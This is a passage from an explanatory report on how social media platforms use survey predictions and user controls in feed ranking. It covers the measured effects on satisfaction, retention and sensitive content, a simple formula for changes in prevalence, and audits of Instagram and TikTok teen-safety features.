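| Satisfaction | Not reported | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | "Satisfied" +0.5% to +0.9%, "dissatisfied" −0.7% to −1.1% |
| Engagement | Like rate +0.17%, skip rate −0.19% | Total engagement +5.2% | Watch time +0.5% to +0.6%, shares about +2% |
| Retention | Sessions per user +0.03% | Improved, no figure given | Seven-day measure +0.04% |

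The retention gains are tiny. An increase of 0.03 per cent is three extra sessions for every 10,000, and with a margin of error of 0.026, the true increase could be close to zero. On a platform with a billion sessions a day, 0.03 per cent would still mean 300,000 more sessions daily. Bakhshi and colleagues label their changes as per cent in one place and percentage points in another, but only per cent makes sense for a count of sessions.

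At TikTok, a better design for the survey prediction model raised long-term retention by 0.01 per cent compared with the company's earlier version. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey predictions help retention, though several platforms had told them privately that they do. Some evidence is now available from three companies, all of it showing a small positive effect.

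The Reels result is much larger than the others on both satisfaction and engagement. It is hard to tell why, because Meta's announcement doesn't give margins of error or say how long the test lasted. Some of the satisfaction gain is also to be expected, since a ranking trained to find videos that match people's interests should raise ratings on a question about that match. The same is true of EASQ. Asking a different question, or surveying people about the whole session, would be a stronger test.

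The interest question helped retention on Reels, even though Bakhshi and colleagues found that it didn't predict who would return. Both findings can be true because a model trained on thousands of answers can choose better videos even when one person's answer about one video is almost useless for predicting whether that person will open the app tomorrow. A question's power to predict return visits is therefore a poor reason to prefer it for ranking unless it also does better in live tests.

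On Kuaishou, people spent about 0.4 per cent more time in the app and were more satisfied with individual videos. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a rise in both time and satisfaction suggests that people are getting better content, not just content that is harder to stop watching. But the companies were also looking for changes that raised engagement. Zhang and colleagues mostly judged their system by how well it predicted the next video a user would click, so they used answers about satisfaction to predict behaviour better.

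Companies are also more likely to publish systems that worked. Workshop participants said that some survey models had not helped retention, and none of those models has its own paper. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, explains in *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* that choosing the best of many experiments exaggerates the winner's effect, because the winner has usually had some luck. It adds that most platforms don't keep a comparison group for longer than three months. The results of Facebook's clickbait experiment were still misleading after one month, so tests of seven or 14 days leave the long-term effect uncertain.

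### Why overall satisfaction and well-being barely change

High ratings for videos can rise by 5.4 per cent without people becoming 5.4 per cent happier with Facebook or with their lives. User-level surveys measure both kinds of happiness directly, and ranking changes rarely affect the results by a measurable amount.

In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", such as comments between friends. Cunningham and colleagues report that this raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5 per cent. A later internal analysis of large changes like this one found that their effects on satisfaction were barely significant or not significant. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, those who had gone six months without the change reported the same general well-being as everyone else.

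Independent experiments have found much the same. Gauthier and colleagues moved people between X's ranked and chronological feeds for seven weeks and found no significant effect on their well-being. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to give 9,386 people either their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five alternatives designed to be more constructive or informative. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election, and they found no effect on well-being.

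Stray and colleagues did find a drop of 0.038 SD in a four-question index of people's experiences on the platforms. Two of the five alternative feeds accounted for most of it: one added news from reliable sources, and the other replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the two parties. The researchers suggest that these feeds may have removed posts people valued, or shown them news and opinions they found unpleasant. None of the five used survey answers to rank posts, so the result isn't evidence against doing so. It does show that a feed designed to be good for people can leave them slightly less pleased with it.

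Part of the difficulty is that small effects take many survey answers to detect. Workshop participants said effects on broad outcomes such as well-being are typically below 0.05 SD after one to six months. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, an experiment needs about 6,300 answers in each group, and for 0.01 SD it needs about 157,000. If 2 per cent of people reply, the company would have to ask nearly 8 million people in each group to detect the 0.01 SD effect.

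The effects are small partly because a ranking change may replace only a few posts in an evening's scrolling, while well-being also depends on health, work, money and family. Narrower questions are more likely to detect a change. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2 per cent fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but general well-being stayed the same. One platform suggested asking about the latest session, as a compromise between asking about one post and asking about life in general.

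These experiments may also miss effects that work through other people, because friends and professional creators keep posting for the ordinary ranking. Some experiments do find larger effects. In one, hiding toxic posts worsened people's mental health by 0.15 SD. So the usual finding of no effect is good evidence that a single ranking change won't noticeably improve well-being within a few months, but weak evidence that feeds don't affect it at all.

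### How common is survey-based ranking?

Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop said they were already using predictions of how users would answer survey questions about individual items. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram have all publicly described models that make such predictions. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which looked at a wider range of services, calls the use of surveys to choose content "far from pervasive". It found that companies often survey users to learn their general mood without using the answers to rank posts, because the answers are noisy and because frequent questions annoy people.

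Both descriptions can be right. The workshop drew mostly on large companies interested in the subject, and a platform with billions of views can collect enough answers from one view in 10,000. At that rate, a platform with a million views a day would get only 100 answers a day. Even on large platforms, it is hard to tell how much a survey term affects the ranking, because companies rarely publish its weight.

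Some companies use survey answers to check a ranking rather than to change it directly. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, surveys users about qualities such as "inspiration" to evaluate new models before launch. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), a study of short-video ranking, treats questionnaire answers as an approximation of the truth and measures how far rankings based on behaviour differ from them.

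Smaller services can ask people once about broad topics. POPROX is a research project that emails subscribers a personalised selection of Associated Press stories. It asks them to rate their interest in 14 subjects, ranks stories separately by those ratings and by past clicks, then merges the two lists. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building*, Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) found little research on how much weight each list should get. Standard tests measure how well a system predicts clicks, and few check whether its recommendations match what people asked for. The POPROX team still relies largely on reading the recommendations and judging whether they look right.

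## How much do survey signals change the amount of sensitive content?

Few published figures show how much survey signals reduce harmful or unwelcome content, and the reductions range from 0.34 to 12 per cent. The smallest was in the test of Meta's interest survey on Facebook Reels, where "integrity violations" fell by 0.34 per cent. Low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent, about 20 times as much. Meta's announcement doesn't define "integrity violations", but the term normally means content that breaks a platform's rules.

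The survey asked how well each video matched the viewer's interests, so people can give a low rating to a harmless video about a sport they don't follow and a high rating to a video that breaks the rules. The published figures fit this. High ratings rose by 5.4 per cent in the same test. If the new ranking treated rule-breaking videos like any others with the same ratings, a fall of 0.34 per cent would mean that viewers had given low ratings to about 47 per cent of them and high ratings to the other 53 per cent. This is a rough estimate because it ignores ratings in the middle of the scale and Meta gives no margins of error.

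The changes were somewhat larger in Meta's 14-day test of the question about returning to the platform. The table shows Bakhshi and colleagues' results, with 95 per cent margins of error.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Prevalence of reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 ± 0.095 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 ± 1.3 |
| Ratio of reports to likes | −0.825 ± 0.075 |

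Bakhshi and colleagues describe these changes as both per cent and percentage points, as they do for sessions. They probably mean per cent here too, because a fall of 2.6 percentage points would mean people had been pressing "not interested" on at least 2.6 per cent of videos.

Even on that reading, the size of the fall in reports is unclear. Likes rose by 0.169 per cent, so a fall of 0.825 per cent in the ratio of reports to likes implies that reports per view fell by about 0.66 per cent, half the fall in the prevalence of reported content. The two measures must count reports differently. For example, one might include every view of a video that anyone has ever reported.

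Some of the improvement was also automatic, because the model that predicted survey answers used signs of negative feedback as some of its inputs. A ranking that lowers videos people are likely to reject will get fewer rejections whether or not the survey adds anything. To isolate the survey's effect, Meta would have to compare this ranking with one that used only the negative-feedback predictions.

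Bakhshi and colleagues also used classifiers to measure low-quality and rule-breaking content. None of these measures appears in their list of statistically significant changes, so the survey signal probably had little effect on them in two weeks.

### What reports and violations leave out

Neither test measured sensitive content itself. A count of violations leaves out everything the rules allow, including most partisan attacks and much bad language. It also depends on how well the platform's software finds violations.

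Reports have a similar limit. In *Facebook Feed AI system*, Meta invites people to report posts they think go against its Community Standards, so someone who hates a post but knows it is allowed has little reason to report it. Some people also report posts that break no rule. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter in which users reported posts to benefit themselves or a cause.

Reports can fall even when the amount of sensitive content people see stays the same. Suppose people who dislike posts mocking a political party report one view in 500, while people who enjoy them report one in 10,000. If a survey-based ranking moves 10,000 views from the first group to the second, the platform can expect one report from those views instead of 20, although the posts get just as many views as before.

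"Not interested" is an even less direct measure of sensitive content, because people also press it on videos that bore them. Users benefit when any of these measures falls, because they are seeing fewer things they object to. But they don't measure how much nudity, hostility or bad language remains in the feed.

### Why the effect can be small

A little algebra shows why a survey can improve satisfaction but barely change the amount of sensitive content. Cunningham states his argument about engagement using covariances between properties of posts, and the same approach works for surveys. A covariance is positive if two things tend to rise together, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

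Give each post three numbers:

- b is its score under the existing ranking.
- s is the predicted chance that the user would answer the survey positively.
- x is 1 if the post is sensitive and 0 if it isn't.

The platform adds a survey term with weight w, so the new score is b + ws. Posts with higher scores get more views. Suppose that a post's views are proportional to e^(score/T), where T sets how strongly views depend on the score. A post that scores T points more than another then gets about 2.7 times as many views. Each post's share of all views is:

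share = e^((b + ws)/T) / (sum of e^((b + ws)/T) over all posts)

If the platform increases w slightly, posts with above-average predictions gain views and the others lose them. Calculus gives the rate at which each post's share changes, where s̄ is the average prediction across all views:

rate of change of share = share × (s − s̄)/T

Prevalence is the sum of the shares of the sensitive posts. Adding up their rates of change gives:

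rate of change of prevalence = Cov(s, x)/T

Because x can only be 0 or 1, the covariance has a simple form. If P is the prevalence, and the gap is the average prediction for sensitive posts minus the average for all other posts, then Cov(s, x) = P × (1 − P) × gap. For a small weight, the total change is therefore about:

change in prevalence = (w/T) × P × (1 − P) × gap

On a hypothetical platform, 10 per cent of views go to sensitive posts and w/T is 0.5. At this weight, a post that the user would certainly rate positively gets about 1.65 times as many views as an otherwise identical post that the user would certainly rate negatively. P × (1 − P) is 0.09, and multiplying this by w/T gives a change in prevalence of 0.045 times the gap. The table shows the result for three gaps. Its last column uses the full formula for shares and assumes that predictions do not vary among sensitive posts or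 among other posts.

| Average prediction, sensitive posts | Average prediction, other posts | Gap | New prevalence, simple rule | New prevalence, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.70 | −0.04 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.50 | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 10.9% | 10.9% |

If people like sensitive posts almost as much as other posts, survey signals hardly change how often sensitive posts are seen. Even if people strongly dislike sensitive posts, about four fifths of the views of them remain. If people prefer sensitive posts, survey signals increase views of them.

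A larger weight would have more effect, but the increase needed depends on the gap. To halve the prevalence to 5 per cent, the platform would need about three times the weight with a gap of −0.5 and about 37 times the weight with a gap of −0.04. At 37 times the weight, the survey would overwhelm most other terms in the ranking.

As w increases, average predicted satisfaction rises at the rate Var(s)/T, where Var(s) is the variance of the predictions (how widely they are spread). A variance is never negative, so adding the survey term can't lower average predicted satisfaction. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, their variance is 0.04, and a w/T of 0.5 raises the average by about 0.02. That gain would be the same in all three cases in the table, although sensitive content falls slightly in one, falls substantially in another and rises in the third.

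### What makes the gap small

Survey signals change the amount of sensitive content only slightly if users' opinions of sensitive posts are close to their opinions of other posts, which Cunningham says platforms have often found. The change can also be small when users do object to sensitive posts, if the model that predicts survey answers misses their objections. For example, if only 30 per cent of readers would approve of a group of hostile posts but the model predicts 65 per cent, the ranking leaves out much of the readers' disapproval.

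Earlier filtering also narrows the gap, because the covariance depends on the posts people currently see, not on everything uploaded. If a platform has already removed or down-ranked the sensitive posts that people most dislike, the remaining ones will be those they mind less, so a new survey term will have less to correct.

Differences between users can also cancel out in the platform-wide average. Suppose a fifth of users are fans of sensitive posts, which make up 30 per cent of their feeds and 5 per cent of everyone else's. If everyone views the same number of posts, the overall prevalence is 10 per cent. If the gap is +0.2 for fans and −0.4 for the others, with w/T still at 0.5, prevalence rises to about 32.1 per cent for fans and falls to 4.1 per cent for the rest. The overall figure only falls to 9.7 per cent, even though four fifths of users see about a sixth less sensitive content,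 which is a worthwhile improvement for them.

The formula covers only the order of a fixed set of posts, but Meta also used the Reels survey to build profiles of users' interests and find more candidate videos to match them. For someone whose interests include sensitive material, this could add more of it.

A two-week test also doesn't account for how people who write posts respond. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, said publishers had complained that the company's incentives led them to produce things they weren't proud of. If a survey term changed those incentives for everyone, publishers might produce fewer such posts, and the long-term effect could be larger than the test suggests. But they might also learn to produce hostile posts that their own followers rate highly.

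### The larger effects in older Facebook tests

Two older results from Facebook's internal documents are much larger than the recent ones. In 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent in a 15-day test.

The other result comes from a model that predicted whether a user would dislike a post. It learned from "lightweight negative feedback", such as pressing the X in the corner of a post to hide it. Adding its predictions to the ranking reduced the prevalence of what Facebook called "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues date this analysis to 2022 but attribute it to the Facebook Papers, the documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen. The news site Gizmodo began publishing those documents in 2022,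 but journalists had them by autumn 2021, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues. The test therefore probably took place in 2021 or earlier.

| Signal added to the ranking | Where | What the company measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted "worth your time" answer | Political posts on Facebook, 2020 | Views of misinformation | −12% |
| Predicted dislike | Facebook, by 2021 | Prevalence of viral inflammatory content | −8% to −10% |
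| Predicted answer about returning | Recommended videos on a Meta platform | Prevalence of reported content | −1.4% |
| Predicted match with interests | Facebook Reels | Integrity violations | −0.34% |

Even if misinformation and rule-breaking videos aren't equally common, that can't explain the difference between falls of 12 and 0.34 per cent. In the formula above, when a kind of content is rare, the percentage by which it falls depends almost entirely on the weight and the gap. If w/T were 0.5 in both tests, the 12 per cent fall would need a gap of about −0.26, and the 0.34 per cent fall a gap of about −0.007. If the gap were the same in both tests, the weight in the political test would have to be nearly 40 times as large. Meta hasn't published the weights, so either the weight or the gap could be responsible for the difference.

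The gap was probably larger for political posts, so the survey had more to correct there. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that high engagement was an especially bad sign in posts about politics and health, and Twitter users wanted the political posts chosen by the algorithm less than those in a chronological feed. In 2020 Facebook was also still ranking political posts higher if people were likely to comment on or share them, a practice it ended in 2021. A survey term added to a ranking without those boosts might have had less effect.

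The effect also depends on what the survey asks. People answering "Is this post worth your time?" judge the post's value, while people asked whether it matches their interests mostly judge its subject. A football supporter could say that a video of fans fighting matches their interests and still regret watching it. In 2019 Facebook asked people whether comments were of high or low quality, and the comments they rated highly tended to score lower on Facebook's measures of bullying and incivility. The predicted-dislike model was a more direct approach, since it was used to identify posts people wanted to get rid of.

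The results also concern different kinds of harm. Readers who recognise that a post has misled them have reason to resent it, so the 12 per cent result is weak evidence that surveys reduce posts people enjoy, such as attacks on their political opponents. The fall of 8 to 10 per cent in inflammatory content is better evidence, and it suggests that a signal of dislike can usefully reduce some sensitive material.

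Satisfaction gains don't explain the difference between the results. In the predicted-dislike test, ratings rose by 3.3 per cent for whether posts were "worth your time", 3.9 per cent for how well they helped people understand political issues, and 4.3 per cent for whether they led to useful political discussions. On Reels, high ratings rose by more than any of these, but violations hardly fell. A company can't infer from an increase in satisfaction that harmful content has fallen by a similar amount.

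The older figures also deserve some caution because they come without margins of error and outsiders can't check how Facebook identified misinformation or inflammatory posts. The 12 per cent result probably comes from a note headed "[LAUNCH] Civic Ranking: Engagement-Based Worth Your Time", which Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list among the leaked documents in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Employees tend to write launch notes about changes that did well. The phrase "engagement-based" also suggests that Facebook predicted survey answers mainly from users' behaviour. If so, even a model based mainly on behaviour can reveal a large gap when it covers the right posts.

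### The "good for the world" experiments

Facebook's experiments with a different survey question show what can happen when the effect on objectionable content is large. In 2020 the company asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times report, describes how engineers used the answers in a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)".

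Facebook engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then ranked those posts lower. Early tests reduced the visibility of objectionable content, but people also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried a version that lowered a larger set of posts by a smaller amount. More objectionable posts stayed in feeds, but neither sessions nor time spent fell, and Facebook approved this version.

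As an invented example, suppose the stronger version halves the views of the worst 2 per cent of posts, while the gentler version cuts the views of the worst 10 per cent by a tenth. If all posts start with equal views, both versions remove 1 per cent of total views, but the stronger one removes five times as many views from the worst 2 per cent. If those posts were especially good at bringing people back, as we would expect from Cunningham's account of sensitive content, the gentler version would lose fewer sessions because it left more of those views in place.

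Roose and colleagues don't report how far sessions or objectionable content fell, so we can't calculate how much use Facebook would have given up for a given reduction in bad posts. The tests may also have been too short to show whether the early loss of sessions would last. It might have reversed, as the early gain did in Facebook's clickbait experiment. But it might also have lasted, since many "bad for the world" posts may not disappoint people the way clickbait does.

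A Facebook spokesman told the reporters that the company never changed the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the employees who had spoken to them had no authority over decisions. But the internal summary explicitly gives the fall in sessions as the reason for trying another approach. The company had found that acting fully on users' answers about which posts were bad for the world reduced visits by more than it was willing to accept.

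The result also depends on whose opinion the model predicted, which the newspaper report doesn't specify. Suppose 60 per cent of all readers would call a mocking post bad for the world, but only 10 per cent of its fans would. If the model predicts the average reader's answer, the post scores 0.6 and gets a large penalty in every feed. If it predicts each person's own answer, the post scores only 0.1 in the feeds of fans, who see most of these posts. Asking whether posts are bad for the world therefore reduces sensitive content much more when the model predicts the average reader's answer. But then the majority decides what a minority sees, instead of each person getting the feed they asked for.

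### Consulting users or justifying a decision

Facebook reportedly chose the "good for the world" question because the answers tracked harms it already measured. According to internal documents quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the question was "meant to support demotion models that would reduce unwanted negative experiences". Demotion means ranking a post lower without removing it. Facebook therefore already had an idea of what it wanted to demote when it chose the question.

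Cunningham explains why a company might work this way. Sensitive content brings criticism from advertisers, app stores, politicians, journalists and the company's own staff. But openly deciding that a post is too sensitive also brings criticism, especially if the post is political. Platforms therefore prefer to use other measures that correlate with sensitivity, and to justify their decisions by what users want or what keeps them coming back.

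Facebook's "hate bait" project illustrates the risk of a more direct approach. Employees built software to find and demote posts that didn't strictly break the hate speech rules but attracted many hateful comments. Two people told Roose and colleagues that Facebook used it only on groups because the policy team thought applying it to pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of the work, disputed this. He said the software could punish publishers for their followers' comments and let hostile users damage a page by flooding it with abuse. On either account, Facebook had to defend its own judgement about which posts to demote, whereas a survey would have let it point to users' judgement.

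A similar question arises over Facebook's decision to show less political content in 2021. A Wall Street Journal article reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes this as part of a push "spurred by user surveys". The push followed criticism of how protesters had used Facebook before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. Both the surveys and the criticism could have influenced the decision. The surveys may have been accurate even if Facebook had political reasons for acting on them.

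Choosing a question because its answers track known harms isn't wrong in itself, either. Researchers often validate a new question by comparing it with something they already measure. If people's answers about what was bad for the world had been unrelated to misinformation, Facebook would have had reason to doubt that the question worked.

If a company tries 20 survey wordings and keeps the one whose answers best match its own toxicity score, those answers are not independent proof that users agree with the company. It can reasonably say that it has found a question that helps to detect toxic posts, but not that users have asked it to remove them.

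The public explanation of a survey may also emphasise something other than its internal purpose. Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) presented "worth your time" as a way to learn which posts people found most valuable. Internally, employees had also measured how much the same question reduced misinformation. The two aims are compatible, but they can conflict. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list an internal document on the trade-offs between showing posts that are worth people's time and demoting harmful ones.

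A company that consults its users should be prepared to accept answers it doesn't like. If people say crude jokes are worth their time, the company could keep showing the jokes, or demote them and say openly that it has other reasons. If it keeps changing the question until people seem to disapprove, it is using the survey to justify a decision it has already made. Outsiders could more easily tell whether a company was consulting its users or justifying a decision if companies published every wording they tried, the answers to each, and the reason for their choice.

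Acting indirectly also makes the ranking less effective at reducing sensitive content. On the invented platform where 10 per cent of views go to sensitive posts, a survey with a gap of −0.04 reduces this to 9.8 per cent. If the platform could identify sensitive posts perfectly and gave sensitivity itself a negative weight of the same size, the share would fall to 6.3 per cent under the full formula. The survey is easier to defend in public partly because users' answers determine the outcome, but for the same reason it can't guarantee the reduction the company wants.

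## Do user controls reduce sensitive content?

Unlike a survey answer, a user control mostly changes the feed of the person who uses it, and it is available at any time. Someone who never wants to see nudity can try to switch it off today, whatever other users think of it. How much sensitive content this removes depends partly on how many people use the controls and partly on the platform, which may act on a request weakly or briefly.

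### What the controls do

The most familiar control is feedback on one post, such as "not interested" or "hide". The platform removes the post and lowers the scores of others like it. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* (updated June 2026), Facebook does this with its short videos and also predicts how likely each person is to hide a video they haven't seen. The predictions use the topics the person tends to watch and the videos they have recently liked, watched or shared. Someone who hides one video of a street fight but watches the next three to the end therefore gives the system mixed evidence. The feedback doesn't last for a set period, and newer behaviour can outweigh it.

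A filter applies to a whole category of material. Software labels posts that contain nudity, for example, or looks for words the user has muted, and the platform removes every match or ranks it lower in the feed. The filter stays on until someone changes the setting, so its effect shouldn't fade, but it misses posts the software fails to recognise.

Switching to a different feed replaces the entire ranking for as long as the person stays on the new feed. X users, for example, can switch from "For You" to "Following". The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds from its posts, and *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has tens of thousands of such feeds. A new feed contains less sensitive material only if its accounts post less of it or its maker screens it out.

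The newest kind of control is an instruction in ordinary language, such as "science news, but nothing partisan". A language model scores posts against the instruction. Users can describe the tone of a post as well as its subject, which most buttons don't allow, and the instruction normally applies until they rewrite it.

### How many people use them

Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few per cent of their users actively use any control other than following accounts. Facebook users gave about 200 positive reactions for every negative one. One platform increased participation up to tenfold with techniques such as showing the control on every post.

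Some people don't know the controls exist. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, surveyed American adults who used YouTube and found that 44 per cent had never heard of its "Not interested" button. Among those who knew about it and had been getting unwanted videos, 83 per cent had used it. The platforms' figure of a few per cent is much lower, but it describes active use, while the survey counted anyone who had ever pressed the button.

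Default settings can affect whether people use a control more than awareness does. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 internal Meta document, made public through a court case, about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72 per cent of people turned the setting on themselves, but 35 per cent left it on when Meta turned it on for them.

The same figures imply that about 65 per cent of people turned the setting off again. Many users will therefore change a default if they notice and dislike its effect. A hidden like count is easy to notice, but people may not notice that a filter has removed a post, so more of them might leave a filter on. But people who enjoy sensitive posts have the most reason to turn the filter off, and they probably see more of those posts than other users do.

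### Do the feedback buttons work?

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the first large test, *Does this button work?*, in 2022. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos for 22,722 volunteers from December 2021 to June 2022. The button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. It sent nothing for volunteers in a control group. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations resembled the rejected videos.

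Liu and colleagues tested the same buttons with 139 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the political left, the political right, criticism of religion, or the "alt-right", a group of channels that promote white nationalism. This filled part of the account's homepage with similar recommendations. The account then repeated one kind of feedback up to 40 times.

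| Feedback | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike a video already watched | 12% | 45% |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" was the least effective button in Mozilla's test and the most effective in the other test. The automated accounts in the other test pressed the button whenever the topic appeared and watched nothing else on it, which is much more persistent than most people would be. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally. The tests also counted different things, since a video can belong to an unwanted topic without closely resembling the one a person rejected. Together, the results suggest that the button can work well but has little effect in ordinary use.

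The alt-right result is the closest of these to a test of sensitive content. Alt-right videos fell from 18 per cent of homepage recommendations to none after repeated use of "Not interested". This result is encouraging, but it rests on five accounts with ten recommendations each, so the fall was from nine videos to zero. None of the buttons had a significant effect on the recommendations YouTube shows beside a playing video.

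Mozilla's volunteers also found that rejected material came back. One person removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough, and three months later was still getting medical horror stories from the same series. Mozilla calls the effect of the controls negligible, which is a harsh description given that one button prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations. According to the technology site 9to5Google, YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. On that account, a person who presses "Not interested" on one racist video shouldn't expect YouTube to stop recommending racist videos in general.

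A more recent audit of TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain why unwanted topics return. The researchers developed a way to copy one account's viewing history to new accounts, so that accounts with the same past could then behave differently. They first trained accounts to show an interest in cooking. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16 per cent for those that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for those that marked them "Not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share in a feed with no personal history.

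The researchers then ran 15 longer experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting. After showing disinterest for 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching the topic while their copies continued to reject it. The topic returned significantly in 11 of the 15 experiments for accounts that had only skipped videos, and in five for accounts that had pressed "Not interested".

It isn't obvious that TikTok should prevent a topic from coming back when a user starts watching it again. Someone who returns to cooking videos may have changed their mind, but for someone trying to stop gambling, a few videos watched in a weak moment can undo a deliberate decision. Kleinberg and colleagues model this conflict as one between an impulsive and a reflective self. A platform that treats recent viewing as the best evidence of what users want will recommend what the impulsive self chooses. Betting came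 back less often than the other topics, in two of five experiments after skipping and one of five after "Not interested".

Two of the topics Kaplan and colleagues studied, betting and fitness, come close to sensitive content, because TikTok's rules limit the circulation of some gambling and body-image videos. But the researchers counted all videos on those topics, including harmless ones, and didn't measure hate speech, nudity or hostility. They also point out that "Not interested" is hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

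### From one person's feed to the whole platform

Even a control that works perfectly for the people who use it may hardly change the platform's overall figures. If removed posts are replaced with harmless ones, then:

fall in prevalence = u × p × e

In this formula, u is the share of all views that belong to people using the control, p is the share of posts in their feeds that were sensitive beforehand, and e is the fraction of those sensitive posts that the control removes. The table uses the same invented platform as before, where 10 per cent of all views go to sensitive posts. The values of u are Meta's figures for the like-count setting, 0.72 per cent and 35 per cent, and the value of e for a strong control is the 88 per cent from the YouTube audit.

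| Control | u | p | e | New overall prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off by default, typical users | 0.72% | 10% | 88% | 9.9% |
| Off by default, heavily exposed users | 0.72% | 30% | 88% | 9.8% |
| On by default, typical users | 35% | 10% | 88% | 6.9% |
| On by default, lightly exposed users | 35% | 4% | 88% | 8.8% |
| On by default, weak filter | 35% | 10% | 20% | 9.3% |

In the first row, each person who used the control saw sensitive posts fall from 10 per cent of their feed to 1.2 per cent, a large improvement for someone who finds such posts distressing. The platform's total changed little only because so few people used the control.

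If the people who leave a filter on are mostly those who were already seeing few sensitive posts, the filter removes less than half as much as it would from the same number of typical users (fourth row). In the last row, a default filter reaches a third of users but removes few sensitive posts because it misses four in five of them.

Controls can also raise overall exposure to sensitive content. Suppose it makes up 10 per cent of every user's feed. If 3 per cent of users turn it down and the control removes 88 per cent of it from their feeds, overall prevalence falls by 0.26 percentage points. If another 1 per cent use the same menu to raise it to 40 per cent of their feeds, prevalence rises by 0.30 points. The net result is a small increase, even though three times as many people asked for less, because each user's share can fall by at most 10 points but can rise by much more.

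The control may be working properly despite that increase. A platform that offers adults a choice about nudity should expect some to choose more of it, and they may be happier with the result. Some workshop participants thought opting in or out of explicit content might be an unusually strong sign of what a person values. But a company can't promise both to follow everyone's choices and to reduce the total amount of sensitive content.

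### Filters and teenagers' accounts

Platforms turn protective settings on by default mainly for teenagers. Instagram's Teen Accounts restrict who can message a teenager and use the strictest version of Hidden Words, a filter for offensive comments and message requests. *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), published by the American children's advocacy group Fairplay, tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. It rated 30 as ineffective or no longer available, nine as partly working and eight as fully working.

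Hidden Words failed to stop a message that the testers sent from one teenager's account to another, calling the recipient a whore and urging suicide. Instagram delivered it without a warning. This is good evidence that the filter can miss plain abuse, though one test message isn't enough to tell how often it does.

The ratings also don't measure how much sensitive content teenagers see. Fairplay gave a tool at most the middle rating if users had to turn it on themselves, or if it reduced harm without preventing it. A filter that halved the amount of violent material in a feed could therefore get the same rating as one that barely worked. In the BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims*, Meta said its protections have led to teenagers seeing less harmful content. A spokeswoman also told TIME that hundreds of millions of teenagers with teen accounts were seeing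 less sensitive content. Meta could be right that teenagers see less of this content on average, even if most of the individual tools have serious gaps.

A wider audit had similar results. NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds* summarises tests of Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube by the university's Center for Cybersecurity, which found 51 of 86 features broken, missing or buried in the settings. According to the Social Science Research Council, in one test a search for material about eating disorders from a teenager's TikTok account prompted the app to suggest searching for "how to pretend to eat your food". A buried feature may work for the few people who find it, so the count doesn't separate features that perform poorly from those that few people use.

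In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) tried to measure exposure directly by classifying more than 7,000 videos and using automated accounts with different ages. In preliminary results, they found minimal differences between what TikTok showed to teen and adult accounts.

*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) is the largest of these audits and covers France, Italy and Sweden. The researchers collected 36,971 videos using accounts registered as 13, 16, 19 and 40 years old. Some accounts only scrolled, while others scrolled, searched for harmful keywords and scrolled again. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to label a tenth of the videos.

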